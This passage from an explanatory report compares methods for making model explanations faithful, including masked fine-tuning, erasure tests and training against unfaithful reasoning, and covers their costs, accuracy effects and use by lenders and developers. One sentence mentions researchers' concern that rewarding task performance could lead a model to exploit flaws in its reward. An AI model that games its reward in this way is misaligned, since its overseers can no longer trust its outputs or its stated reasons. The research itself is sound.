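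The erasure test takes much less computation for a model with masked fine-tuning, since it needs no simulators. For the smaller model, the test took about 38 minutes on all 16 datasets, and checking that the masked texts were in-distribution for the model took about another two hours. These times exclude computing the explanations and are for a classifier with 125 million weights, so they aren't a good estimate for a chatbot.

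### Effects on accuracy

Masked fine-tuning has the most reassuring results. Madsen and colleagues found that it did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text for any of the 16 datasets, and some scores improved. However, up to three of five training runs were unstable for the larger model on two sets of artificial stories. They attribute this to settings that weren't designed for such data. A developer could discard the unstable runs but would then have to train replacements.

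Hase and Potts' training usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, accuracy stayed at 98.5% on the school science questions used for training and fell from 90.2% to 90.1% on harder science and engineering questions that the model hadn't seen in training. Serious damage to the model's reasoning would probably have lowered its score on the harder questions, since another model did 20 points better on them when it could reason first.

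However, these scores don't cover everything a model can do. Training made the model worse at rewriting chains of thought, so Hase and Potts had to use a copy without that training for that step. A bank whose chatbot also drafts letters would want to test the letters after training too.

Hase and Potts suspect that they could easily recover the lost accuracy by also rewarding correct answers, but Cheah and colleagues expect that rewarding task performance would put more pressure on the model's answers, and might make training unstable or encourage the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Neither group tested combining the rewards. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure how their training affected task performance, so it could have reduced accuracy by any amount while improving faithfulness.

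The loss of accuracy can be large. When Doi and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to list important words, its accuracy on news topics fell by more than 20 points. REAL-X, a learn-to-faithfully-explain method, was 4 points less accurate on handwritten digits than a model that used the full images, which was within the limit the researchers had set.

Even without training, asking for an explanation may change a model's answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which it lowered performance, though they don't give figures. They also cite a study in which adding "Please answer this question" to the prompt had a negative effect, so the drop may come as much from sensitivity to wording as from explaining. A user can avoid this problem by asking for the explanation in a follow-up message. Asking for a chain of thought often raises accuracy, as the 20-point improvement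 suggests.

### A firm that uses a closed model

Suppose a lender screens applications with a closed model and can only send it text. The realistic option is to ask the model for an explanation after each decision. Before showing these explanations to applicants, the lender should measure the simulatability gain on about 500 pairs of past applications that differ in one or two details. This takes up to 1,000 decisions, 500 explanations and 1,000 predictions. If the gain is close to zero, the explanations aren't worth showing as reasons.

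If the gain is good, the lender should still test religion, sex and any other feature the law forbids it to consider, on perhaps 5,000 decisions each. These tests will cost more than everything else combined, but the explanations can't replace them.

When a single applicant complains, the lender can change the disputed detail in her application and run the original and changed versions ten times each. This is cheaper than asking the model why it rejected her. The 20 calls would show whether the detail makes a large difference to her case, and the lender wouldn't have to trust any explanation.

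### A developer who controls the weights

A developer with access to the weights should first decide whether the task needs a chatbot. If the model only has to sort short customer complaints into categories, a small classifier with masked fine-tuning is a strong choice, because the developer can train it in hours, check its explanations with little compute and expect little or no loss of accuracy. Even the full search for the best explanation is practical for short complaints, though masking one word at a time is better for long ones.

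If users need explanations in prose, the developer could start with a run about the size of the $6.25 experiment, using influences that matter for the product, such as a user's stated opinion. The developer should hold back some kinds of influence for testing, including ones that count against an answer, because Hase and Potts' training barely helped with those. It should also keep the original model for rewriting and for checking whether decisions have changed.

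The accuracy loss may then matter more than the computing bill. On 10,000 loan decisions, a loss of 1 to 2 percentage points means 100 to 200 more mistakes. A developer might accept that for a model that reports when a user's opinion has influenced its answer, especially if the users are professionals who can correct its mistakes. But if nobody knows which influences to train on, the developer would do better to spend the money looking for them first.
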